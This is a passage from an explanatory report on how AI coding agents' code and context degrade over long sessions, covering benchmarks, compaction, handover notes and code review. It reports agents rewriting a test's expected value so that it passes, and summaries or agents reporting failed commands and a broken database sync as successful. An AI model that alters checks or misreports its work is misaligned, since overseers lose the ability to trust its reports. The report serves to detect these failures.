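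A better starting level is still worth having. At the agents' average rate of 0.026 per checkpoint, GPT-5.5's code would take about ten checkpoints to erode by the 0.28 that the prompt saved. But with the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29, although GPT-5.3 Codex solved no fewer. Both prompts also raised costs, by 12% on average. Each model was run only once with each prompt, and the loss of correctness is less certain than the gain in structure.

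### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark, has a public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, that includes models released after the paper. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, 16.33%, at a very high effort setting. It passed 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5, but cost $3.87 per checkpoint, compared with $1.51 for GPT-5.5. Core scores have improved more, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 74%. The progress on long single tasks described in the previous section has so far had little effect on the strict score.

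Newer models don't reliably write less eroded code either. Average erosion was 0.56 for that GPT-6 Astra run, 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.75 for GPT-6 Sol, against 0.49 for GPT-5.5. More effort seems to help. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at very high effort, and it also fell for Astra and GPT-6 Sol, though Astra's two runs used different versions of the agent program. The lowest figure on the leaderboard, 0.28 for GPT-5.4, matches the run with the anti-slop prompt, though the entry isn't labeled as such.

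These are averages over whole problems, so they don't show whether the newer models' code deteriorates more slowly. Verbosity is best left out of the comparison because, for many runs, Snorkel AI lists a share of wasteful lines higher than total verbosity, which is impossible by definition.

### Whether the inherited code causes the failures

Orlanski and colleagues didn't test whether the rising erosion causes the falling pass rates. They never gave an agent a late checkpoint together with a well-designed program, so the late checkpoints may simply be harder. Their data also provide evidence against erosion as the cause, since its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.018. Program length had a stronger correlation with that pass rate, at −0.212, and longer programs also tended to be followed by a more expensive checkpoint, with a correlation of 0.502. Erosion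 may still make the code slower for people to read, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

Answering the question requires testing the same request on two different workspaces. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. It has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total, 5 to 15 per task, in which later rounds extend, correct or contradict earlier ones. In the persistent condition, the agent keeps its own workspace and conversation throughout. After each round, tests check every requirement that is still valid, and the first failure ends the run, with zero credit for the remaining rounds. The agent gets four attempts at each task, and a round earns credit if any attempt passes it. In the single-round condition, the evaluators first bring the workspace to a correct state with their own reference solution, and the agent gets one attempt at that round alone.

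Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started from the correct workspace (the single-round condition) than when they continued from their own earlier work (the persistent condition). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.7% in the single-round condition and 54.0% in the persistent one. Opus 4.6 had the highest single-round score, 78.9%, but its persistent score was only 44.0%. The average single-round score stayed between 52% and 57% in rounds three to eight, so the requests themselves weren't getting much harder. Persistent scores fell from 46.7% in round one to 21.3% in round five and 7.7% in round ten.

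Shen and colleagues conclude that the accumulated workspace causes much of this decline. The scoring makes that hard to establish, because runs end at the first failure, so scores would fall even if the agent's earlier code did no harm. If Opus 4.7 had a constant 76.7% chance of passing each round, regardless of what it had built, its persistent score over nine rounds (about the average length) would be 33% with one attempt and 69% with four independent ones. Four attempts by the same model at the same task are neither identical nor independent, so the expected score lies between those two figures, as does the measured 54.0%.

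The same problem also affects their finding that agents could solve 57% of their failed persistent rounds when they started from the correct workspace. The 13 agents' average single-round score is 51%, and we would expect a share close to that if many of the failed rounds were ones the agent never reached.

The design is suited to finding a cause, but the result doesn't yet separate damage in the workspace from ordinary compounding. It also doesn't separate the effects of the code from those of the conversation, since the agent kept both. The ChainSWE comparison in the previous section is still the better evidence that inherited code matters.

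### One request or several

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each task's final program fixed and changes only how the agent gets there. The researchers took 792 programming tasks with tests for both correctness and security, and used a language model to rewrite each one as a three-request conversation. People checked the results. In expansion conversations each request adds functionality, in editing conversations the user changes their mind, and in refactoring conversations the user asks for a tidier structure.

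Claude Opus 4 wrote correct and secure code for 51.9% of the tasks when it got everything in one request. That fell to 30.8% for expansion, 41.7% for editing and 47.7% for refactoring. Agent programs didn't prevent the drop. GPT-5 in the coding tool Aider fell from 53.0% with a single request to 25.7% for expansion.

Two control experiments make it unlikely that length explains this. Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two requests with unrelated tasks, which made the conversation longer but gave the model nothing to build on. OpenAI's o4-mini then scored 58%, about the same as its 56.8% with a single request. With the related requests, it scored 38.7%. When the researchers put all three related requests into one long prompt, it scored 51.8%. So most of the loss appears only when the model has to build on its own earlier answers.

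This is good evidence of causation, at least for short programs and the models of 2025. The expansion tasks may have a flaw, though. The researchers joined the code from all the requests before testing it, so a leftover piece from an early answer could make the whole program fail. The earlier code also stays in the conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's old design from the effect of its old text.

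A smaller test varied the number of requests. Rawal and colleagues extended 50 of the tasks to five, seven and ten requests and tried three models:

| Model | 1 request | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54% | 48% | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 50% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 36% | 36% | 34% | 32% |

Every score falls, but each task is worth two percentage points, so the drops between three requests and ten amount to only five, two and two tasks. For Gemini and DeepSeek, going from one request to three lowered the score more than the next seven requests combined. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and the sample is too small to show how steep the decline is.

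Agents usually edit files rather than rewrite them. In the same study, when models had to supply only their changes after the first request, GPT-4o's share of correct and secure programs in the editing tasks fell from 40.1% to 29.1%. The share of programs that worked but were insecure, which are silent errors for a team without security tests, rose from 16.0% to 19.8%.

### Requests that break what already worked

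Some kinds of request seem to damage code much more than others. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 542 small Python tasks through the same eight turns and ran each task's original tests after every turn. The six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the small Llama-3.1-8B, were old by the time the study appeared in July 2026. They worked as plain chat models and couldn't run their code.

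In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code passed fewer of the task's original tests after turn eight than after turn one. The table gives the average share of tests passed for three of the models.

| Turn | Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the function | 90.2% | 87.6% | 76.1% |
| 2 | Add input checks and error handling | 79.9% | 81.3% | 63.0% |
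| 3 | Accept more kinds of input | 75.9% | 80.4% | 49.5% |
| 4 | Store earlier results for reuse | 75.1% | 78.4% | 47.8% |
| 5 | Add functionality | 75.1% | 78.5% | 47.8% |
| 6 | Turn the function into a class | 74.9% | 78.5% | 47.4% |
| 7 | Add logging and statistics | 74.8% | 78.3% | 47.7% |
| 8 | Make the algorithm faster | 72.4% | 75.8% | 31.6% |

The requests for input checks and for more kinds of input account for 14 of the 18 points GPT-4o lost. It lost about one more point over the next four requests, even though the program kept growing, so the damage doesn't seem to compound steadily. Some losses were also temporary. DS-R1-Distill-32B, a reasoning model that Ma and colleagues tested, fell to 24.7% at turn three and recovered to 56.8% by turn six.

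New input checks are so harmful because they can reject input the original task allowed. The researchers classified 384 failures by hand, and this type was the most common, at 28.6%. In the shop, a developer might ask the agent to validate order totals, and the agent might require every total to be greater than zero. The export would then fail on a fully refunded order. New logic that contradicted the old accounted for 26.6% of failures, while the model lost track of an earlier requirement in only 21.1%.

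This explains why reminders helped less than tests. DeepSeek-V3 finished at 80.1% instead of 75.8% when it was given a recap of all the earlier requests before each turn. The researchers also tried a gate that ran the original tests after each turn. If the result had got worse, the gate gave the model its last passing version and one more try. With the gate, DeepSeek-V3 finished at 87.9%, and the share of tasks with a regression fell from 43.2% to 12.5%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.6% to 47.3%. These gains are somewhat inflated because the gate used the same tests that produced the final score, and they don't show how the gate would affect behaviour that no test covers.

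The same tests ran before and after each turn, so the models' changes almost certainly broke working behaviour. It is less clear whether the type of request was responsible. Every task received the requests in the same order, with input checks always second, so their effect can't be separated from the effect of making the first change to fresh code. The explanation from the hand-classified failures is plausible, but a study would have to shuffle the order to confirm it.

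Shen and colleagues found something similar with much newer models. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the requests that only extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. This is also an association, because the researchers never swapped one type of request for another at the same point in a task, but it fits the older models' failures. A reviewer with little time should look hardest at changes that tighten or reverse an existing rule.

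### Signs to watch for

A function that grows with every request is the easiest sign to measure. For Python, the free tool Radon lists every function with a complexity above 10:

```
radon cc -s -n C src/
```

Running it before and after a session shows which functions are new to the list and which have grown. A function that was already on the list and grows again deserves attention first, since that is how `main()` in the forge problem reached a complexity of 92. Erosion is only weakly linked to later failures, so the result isn't evidence of a bug, but it is a reason to read the function or have the agent split it before the next feature.

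Duplicated code is harder to spot in a diff, because the reviewer sees the new copy but not the original. It causes errors when somebody corrects only one of the two. If the shop's spreadsheet and its monthly summary each contain their own refund calculation, a fix to the first leaves the second wrong, and the two no longer match. Whenever an agent fixes a calculation, searching the project for the old lines can reveal copies it missed. Several near-identical blocks within one diff, like the seven pairs of branches in forge, are a sign that the agent is duplicating code it should reuse.

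Old tests that change alongside a new feature are the most serious of these signs. A new feature normally needs new tests, and existing ones should keep passing as they are. None of the four studies measured how often agents rewrite old tests, because the agents had no way to edit the tests that scored them. In an ordinary project they can, and an edited test disables the very check that worked best in Ma and colleagues' experiment. This command shows changes to test files that existed before the session, assuming that the shared branch is called `main` and the tests are in `tests/`:

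```
git diff --diff-filter=MD main...HEAD -- tests/
```

Someone should be able to name the request behind every change to a test's expected value. In the shop's session, these changes would include the refund test's value going from 80 to 100, though no one had asked for refunds to stop counting.

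## Deciding when to compact, restart or end a session

A session's history grows along with its code. Eventually someone has to decide whether to let the agent continue with the full history, compact it, start a new session with a written handover, or stop and send the work for review.

### How long real sessions run

Most sessions end before anyone has to decide whether to compact or restart them. The typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and Anthropic reports that the median turn lasts around 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

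Some users run much longer sessions. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions donated by 29 people, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 turns, with an average of 214. Compaction occurred in 42 sessions, about four times in each. One session ran for 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps. The researchers sought out long sessions, so their collection shows how long a session can get but not how common such sessions are.

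### What a longer history does to a model

In early research on long inputs, models answered questions best when the relevant document came at the start or end of the input and worst when it came in the middle, a result known as "lost in the middle". In later experiments, accuracy fell as inputs got longer even when the models had no trouble finding the information.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues put everything needed to solve a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. They checked separately whether the model could recite the needed information word for word. At 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

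Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank space instead of irrelevant text. The drop was small on short programming problems, where 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.1 points from 68.3% and Gemini's by 1.8 points from 86.0%.

Those models date from 2024. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points at the greater length, though one model lost none. Most models also invented more answers at that length. Claude Code's context window can hold a million tokens, but BestHub's *Mastering Claude Code*, a second-hand account of Anthropic's advice, says performance typically starts to suffer at around 300,000 to 400,000. These figures are too far apart to give a general limit.

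Most of a coding session's history is tool output, such as file contents and command logs. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *CliffCompaction* that tool output made up 56% of one agent's tokens on a set of command-line tasks. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later referred to only 27% of their tool-output tokens. They probably used more, since an agent can rely on a file without repeating anything from it. Old output can also mislead an agent. After the shop's agent edits `order_total`, the history still contains the old version of the function. According to *Tokalator* (2026), in a test of 18 models, long inputs hurt performance more when they contained distracting content.

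Removing old output doesn't reliably help. Nguyen and colleagues cut the history to short excerpts whenever it reached 16,000 tokens, and Kimi K2.6 then solved 61.4% of tasks, compared with 59.2% with the full history. That difference is within the variation between runs, but the result suggests that much of the history can be removed without harm.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found the opposite: success fell faster with task length when the models had a shortened history. However, it used artificial tasks and older models. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found that the timing of deletion greatly affected how often a coding agent called Trae got stuck in a loop. Trae looped in 67 runs when the program immediately deleted half the tokens in each tool output, in nine when the program delayed the deletion, and in two to five when it deleted nothing.

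A shorter history also can't remove difficulty that comes from the work itself. On the coding tasks in *ProgramDistill* (2026), scores fell as the number of dependent repairs rose, even among runs with similar context lengths.

A long history can also make agents less likely to follow early instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that are told at the start to run the tests after every edit and later stop doing so, even though the instruction is still in the context. Its remedy is a short reminder when the rule applies.

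*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured this kind of lapse in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the start, the agent read a file with an instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. The odds that it would comply fell by about 5.6% with each further function. If the odds fell steadily at that rate, an agent that complied 90% of the time on the first function would comply 80% of the time on the fifteenth.

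The actual decline was uneven, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a planned test. Neither the file's length, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position in it had a detectable effect. An automatic check for the comment would therefore be a better safeguard than moving the rule to the top of the file.

### Where compaction loses or changes facts

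Compaction works in roughly the same way in most agent programs, and a fact can go wrong at each step:

1. The program typically keeps the system instructions, the first request and the last few steps word for word, and sends everything else to a model to summarise. A rule that the developer added in the tenth message is part of what gets summarised.
2. The model shortens this material. It leaves some facts out and rewords others. "No customer email addresses in the file" might become "remove the email column", which would allow an address in another column.
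3. The model adds its own reasoning. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them ask for decisions or next steps. The model often has to infer these, because no tool has reported them.
4. The agent continues from the summary and can't tell which entries came from a tool and which the summarising model inferred. Nguyen and colleagues add that a mostly correct summary makes the agent less likely to reopen the original files.
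5. At the next compaction, the old summary is part of the material to be summarised. A fact missing from it is lost, and a false entry looks like an established one.

Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from tasks in simulated apps. They found no source in the tool output or the previous summary for 3.4% of entries that recorded exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of open to-do items. Entries without a source are not necessarily false, because a to-do item is a plan, and an entry that only repeated the user's request also counted as having no source.

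In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analyzed, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and three contradicted the output. The most common problem, found in 15 runs, was that the summary had reworded a constraint. One user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary reworded this as sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had.

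Compaction also lowered the overall success rate. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84.1% of a separate set of app tasks with its full history and 76.8% with compaction, and its average number of steps rose from 12.1 to 18.6.

Evidence from coding is recent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026) found only one strong study of compaction, and it included no coding tasks. In November, *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 current models as summarisers on 200 tasks, 96 of them in coding. The researchers used only tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs. They stopped one successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with the files as they stood.

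The agent then completed 74% of the coding tasks, averaged over the 12 summarisers, and 81% with the best one, Claude Opus 5. The average was only 43% on tasks that involved searching for information. A coding agent has an advantage because its files preserve much of its progress. To measure how much the files helped, the researchers also had the agent continue the coding tasks without a summary.

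| Point of interruption | Files only | Files and summary |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters of the way | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Early in the task, the summary didn't help. Later it added about 14 points, probably because by then it contained decisions and rejected approaches that the files didn't show.

The losses may be smaller in ordinary use. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, so a summary was at most a few hundred tokens long. The agent also could take only as many actions as the original run had left, so repeating a few could make it fail.

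Chen and colleagues also found that the agent more often repeated finished work when the summary had left out something critical, and was more likely to stop early when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that, in data-analysis tasks, compaction barely changed how stronger agents worked, but in one group of weaker agents it raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23%.

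### A killed command recorded as a success

The July 2026 case study *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a false entry in a Claude Code summary. A script was sending queries to an outside service. The first two results appeared in the terminal, but a time limit killed the script before it could save them. The command ended with exit code 143, which means the system had terminated it.

The compaction summary nevertheless listed both queries as completed and included their results. A new session, running on a different Claude model, treated the results as confirmed, as did the author and a separate Claude chat. When the author finally opened the output file, it contained no successful results.

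The paper's claim about compaction is based on this one case. It counts four "structurally identical" failures over two days of one person's work, but the other three didn't involve compaction. In one, the agent reported that a database synchronisation was working when it had been failing silently for 20 days. The paper calls the main failure reproducible and gives instructions for reproducing it, but doesn't report repeating it. It also doesn't explain how the output file could record 11 failed attempts if the script died before writing its results.

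We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible, since terminal output looks the same in the history whether or not the script later saved it. Checking the exit code and opening the saved file before recording a result as confirmed takes little effort.

### A change in manner, often from the start

People who work with an agent for hours sometimes notice that it sounds different. Ding and colleagues tested this by copying a session at various points and asking the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They compared its answer with the one the same model gave after meaningless text of equal length. A judge model rated how much each answer sounded like a typical AI assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3.

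On the session with 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history than after the meaningless text. Across all 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction made almost no difference, changing scores by an average of −0.03 points over 169 compactions.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the average was above zero with some of the five families of judge models and below zero with others. The effect also concerns the model's manner rather than the correctness of its code. A history from the same task made the agent's next tool call more accurate, which the researchers attribute to useful context. There is therefore no reason to restart a session just because the agent has started to share opinions. The change matters more if another program reads the model's replies, since some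 models broke strict format rules when they answered without tools.

### Continue, compact, restart or stop

| Choice | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent keeps every instruction and file it has read | Old output misleads it, and early rules lose influence | It edits from an outdated version of a file or skips a standing rule |
| Compact | It is quick and clears out old output in the middle of a task | The summary drops a rule, rewords it or turns a guess into a fact | The agent repeats finished work, loops or declares success too early |
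| Restart with a handover | A person controls what carries over, and the model no longer sees its old mistakes | The note leaves out a reason or repeats a false claim | The agent reverses an earlier decision or retries a rejected approach |
| Stop and send for review | Nothing more gets built on an error nobody has noticed | The reviewer misses the error or gets work too unfinished to judge | The reviewer has to ask what the change should do, or the fault appears after merging |

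According to a second-hand summary, *Claude Code Session Management & 1M Context*, Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* recommends continuing while the whole history is still relevant, compacting when old debugging output fills a session mid-task, and clearing the history for a new task. When the agent has taken a wrong approach, the guide recommends rewinding the conversation to before the mistake. Rewinding keeps the useful file reads and removes the failed attempt, whereas correcting the agent in the next message would leave that attempt in the history.

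Cost is a weak reason to keep a long history. Providers store their processing of earlier text and charge less to reuse it, and any change to the history loses part of that saving. Nguyen and colleagues put the price of unstored input at five to six times that of stored input. But the agent sends the history again at every step, so shortening it soon saves more than it costs, and their method cut total costs by up to half. The delay from processing the changed history can be more noticeable than the cost. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) recorded a median wait for the first output of about 69 seconds without stored processing and 2.8 seconds with it, though only in one engineer's setup.

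Starting a new session clears the history but leaves any faults already in the files. In SlopCodeBench, the agent started every checkpoint with a new conversation, and the code still got worse. If the agent changed the expected result in the shop's refund test from 80 to 100 during the first session, the agent in the second session sees a passing test with 100 as the correct answer. It is less likely to notice the problem than the agent in the first session, because the failed test that revealed it is no longer in the history.

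It is best to find a stopping point before the context window fills up, such as when a piece of work is finished, the tests pass and the agent has committed the code. If the next task is unrelated, a restart loses little. If the next task depends on code nobody has checked, such as a new totals function, the session should stop for review before more code relies on it.

Compaction is most useful when the agent is mid-task and still needs its recent reasoning. The developer should restate the important rules in the next message, since the summary may have dropped or reworded them. If the agent then keeps reopening the same files or repeats finished work, restarting from the last good commit is safer than compacting again, because the second summary would be based on a history that is already missing something.

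### Writing a handover note

Suppose the shop's session has run for 180 steps and the developer wants to add the PDF version in a new one. An automatic summary might read: "Export finished, all tests passing. Refund totals fixed. Exchange rates loaded. Next: PDF version." A new agent would start on the PDF straight away. A handover note for the same session could look like this:

```text
TASK
Add a button that downloads the month's orders as a spreadsheet.

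RULES, IN THE USER'S WORDS
- "The file must not include customers' email addresses."
- "Put the customer's name in each row."

Three claims were verified at commit 4e1a9c2. The test suite passes, based on a pytest run that returned exit code 0, although the refund test below qualifies this result. The October file has no email addresses, based on a search of the downloaded file for "@" that found no matches. It also has every October order, based on a count of 1,318 rows in the file and 1,318 October orders in the database.

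ASSUMED, NOT CHECKED
- Totals are right after a refund. This session changed the
  refund test's expected value from 80 to 100 without being
  asked to.
- The file is complete when the exchange-rate service fails.
  The code skips any order whose rate it cannot get.

Two tasks are unfinished. load_rates.py hit the time limit (exit code 143) after printing 6 of 14 currencies, and rates.json does not exist. Work on the PDF version has not started.

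START HERE
1. Ask the user how refunds should count. Fix order_total()
   and the test before adding the PDF version.
```

Every entry under "Verified" gives a check that the next session can repeat and the commit it applies to. If the code changes, the entry is out of date. The rules are in the user's own words because rewording was the most common cause of failure in Min and Chen's analysis. Recording the exit code keeps the six printed currencies from being summarized as "exchange rates loaded".

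The refund entry took more work than the others. "All tests pass" is true and easy to write, but finding the changed value requires comparing the test files with their state before the session. The agent can draft the note, but if it writes from memory, it may make the same mistakes as in a compaction summary. It should run each check again while drafting, and the developer should compare the rules with the original messages.

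The evidence for such notes is indirect. Min and Chen had a separate model delete summary entries without a source, which raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The handover note instead keeps unsupported entries and labels them, because a person can still settle an open question such as how refunds should count. The next agent may ignore the label, so the user should first ask it to repeat the checks and resolve the refund question, and request the PDF version in a later message.

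## Sizing a change so that a reviewer can check it

When a session ends, its diff goes to a reviewer who didn't watch the work. In the shop example, the diff for the export has 400 changed lines in nine files. Under a common rule, a reviewer should cover about 200 lines an hour, take on 200 to 400 lines at a sitting, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The export would then need two hours and two sittings. The rule goes back to three studies of code that people wrote, and only one of them covered anything like a modern pull request.

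### Where the usual limits come from

In 1976, Michael Fagan described how teams at IBM inspected designs and code before testing. A moderator led a small group with fixed roles. The members got an overview, prepared alone, met to review the material, and then checked the repairs. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that these inspections found most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%. The teams worked slowly, at roughly 100 to 150 statements an hour, and Fagan kept meetings to two hours because people found fewer errors after that.

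The report came from inside one company, and the 80% includes only errors that somebody eventually found. The pace was also for a group whose members had already prepared. Kamalı and colleagues cite later work by Votta, who found that people discover most defects while preparing alone. A single reader may therefore lose little by skipping the meeting, but that doesn't show how fast they should read.

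The limits of 200 to 400 lines and 60 to 90 minutes come from SmartBear, a company that sells review software. In 2006, it published a study of 2,500 reviews, covering 3.2 million lines, that about 50 developers at Cisco did with its tool over ten months. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines in larger changes and when they read faster.

The number of defects found per thousand lines is hard to interpret because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose a reviewer finds 3 defects in a change of 100 lines and 6 in a change of 600. The rate falls from 30 per thousand lines to 10, but if the changes contained 6 and 12 defects, the reviewer found half of them both times. Large changes often contain repetitive code with few defects per line, so some of the decline at Cisco may have had nothing to do with tired reviewers. The time limit has even less evidence behind it,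 and seems to rest mainly on a general belief about how long people can concentrate.

The best evidence for the hourly rate comes from a 2009 study by Kemerer and Paulk. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their time and every defect they find. The developers compiled and tested the programs after reviewing them, so the researchers could estimate what share of the defects each review had removed. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower removed more than half of the defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. However, these were training exercises, and the developers were reviewing their own work. They also chose their own reading speed, so they may have slowed down on programs that looked suspicious.

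The evidence therefore gives some support to a pace of 200 lines an hour, but much less to a maximum of 400 lines. A reviewer who keeps to the pace may still miss close to half of the defects. Nobody seems to have tested any of these limits on code written by an agent. The right pace for that code could well be slower, because the reviewer can't count on the author knowing why each line is there.

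### More files, and which one comes first

Recent research has moved from counting changed lines to counting changed files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests (PRs) from 182 GitHub projects in *Does Order Matter?*, each changing more than one file. With each additional file in a PR, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. If a file in a two-file PR has a 50% chance of a comment, that chance would be 35% in a nine-file PR like the shop's and 16% in a twenty-file PR.

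A reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to say about it, so comments are an imperfect sign of attention. Files with more comments were also no less likely to need a bug fix later.

The study also found that PRs with around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and that both very small and very large PRs did worse. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small PR may not give reviewers enough context. But the measure is coarse. Of the files that came first in their PR, 57% were involved in a later bug fix, and many of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the change under review. Very small PRs may also do worse because some are quick repairs to files that keep breaking. The result is a weak reason to aim for ten files, but it is a reason not to make changes as small as possible.

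Most review tools list files alphabetically, and the order affects what reviewers find. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, looked at 219,476 pull requests and found that files near the top of the list got more comments. They then ran an experiment, planting two types of defect and switching the positions of the files containing them. Position made no difference for one type, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If half of reviewers find such a defect in the first file, about a quarter would find it in the last.

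In the shop's project, `tests/` comes after `shop/` in the alphabet, so the refund test that the agent rewrote is among the last things the reviewer sees. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) reports that sorting files by the size of the change ranked them better than alphabetical order did, most clearly in Kotlin code. That wouldn't help here, because a one-line edit would still end up at the bottom.

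The developer can suggest a reading order in the PR description. A reviewer who reads the diff on their own machine can also set the order with Git, by listing file patterns in a text file:

```
printf 'tests/*\nshop/totals.py\n' > review-order.txt
git diff -Oreview-order.txt main...HEAD
```

This shows the tests first, then the totals function, then everything else.

### Experiments with divided changes

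The usual advice for a large diff is to split it. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 28 developers and students. The researchers prepared a change of about 100 lines across seven files in a small Java game. It combined a new feature with a refactoring, which restructures code and should leave its behaviour the same. Half the participants received everything in one PR, and the other half received the feature and the refactoring separately. The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 had 42 chances to find one.

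| | One PR | Two PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss in defects found. It also provides little evidence about large diffs, because the undivided change had only 100 lines. Still, it doesn't support the idea that separating a refactoring helps people find more bugs.

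Fewer false alarms help, particularly when an agent wrote the code. A human author can respond to a mistaken comment by explaining why the code is right, but an agent may simply change working code and break it.

The participants took about 14 minutes for 100 lines, which is over 400 lines an hour, and missed more than half of the planted defects. They might have found more at half the speed, but the researchers didn't vary the pace.

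Other experiments were more favourable to small changes. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, participants did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when the researchers had separated unrelated changes. The experiment was small, with 18 students and 36 reviews according to *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024). di Biase and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in which reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. There is fairly good evidence that small changes are easier to check. It is less certain that splitting a large change brings the same benefit, since the pieces still depend on one another.

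### What is different when an agent wrote the code

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that existing studies contradict each other on whether agents open larger pull requests than people do. Its own analysis of GitHub data also reached opposite conclusions about how independently people review agents' work, depending on whether the developer who had started the agent counted as a reviewer or as the author.

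For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in the summer of 2026. Among those who answered the question, 47% said the PRs they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Asked about the change since AI-assisted coding arrived, 60% said this happened more often and 13% said less often. That gap is large, but the answers rely on memory, and only 9% of the people invited took part, so reviewers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

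The survey also suggests that size is only part of the problem. Among respondents, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it had become less common. A human author's explanation can save the reviewer a lot of reading, so the same 400 lines take longer to check when the author can't give one.

#### Longer conversations with fewer questions

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Each conversation was a thread of comments on a particular block of changed code. They report that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code.

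A round here is one comment in a thread, so 11.8% more rounds doesn't necessarily mean that agents' pull requests went back for revision more often. The average thread about human-written code had 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five threads. The comparison also uses only a small part of the data, because just 6,519 of the threads began with a person commenting on an agent's code. Some of the extra comments came from the agents, which tended to reply where a human author might have just fixed the code. In one 16-turn thread, a reviewer asked the agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, and only later said that it couldn't create pull requests.

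Questions and requests for clarification made up 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code but only 17% of those on agents' code. Suggestions that neither asked a question nor mentioned a weakness made up 11.7% and 32.6%, respectively. People seem to give an agent instructions where they would ask a colleague for reasons. That is understandable, but asking a question such as "Why did the expected refund change?" also helps a reviewer discover when a change was made for no reason.

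The projects and tasks differed as well as the authors, so these differences don't prove that reviewers behaved differently because an agent wrote the code. They also cover only changes that got a comment. In a separate sample, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' PRs.

#### Too much trust

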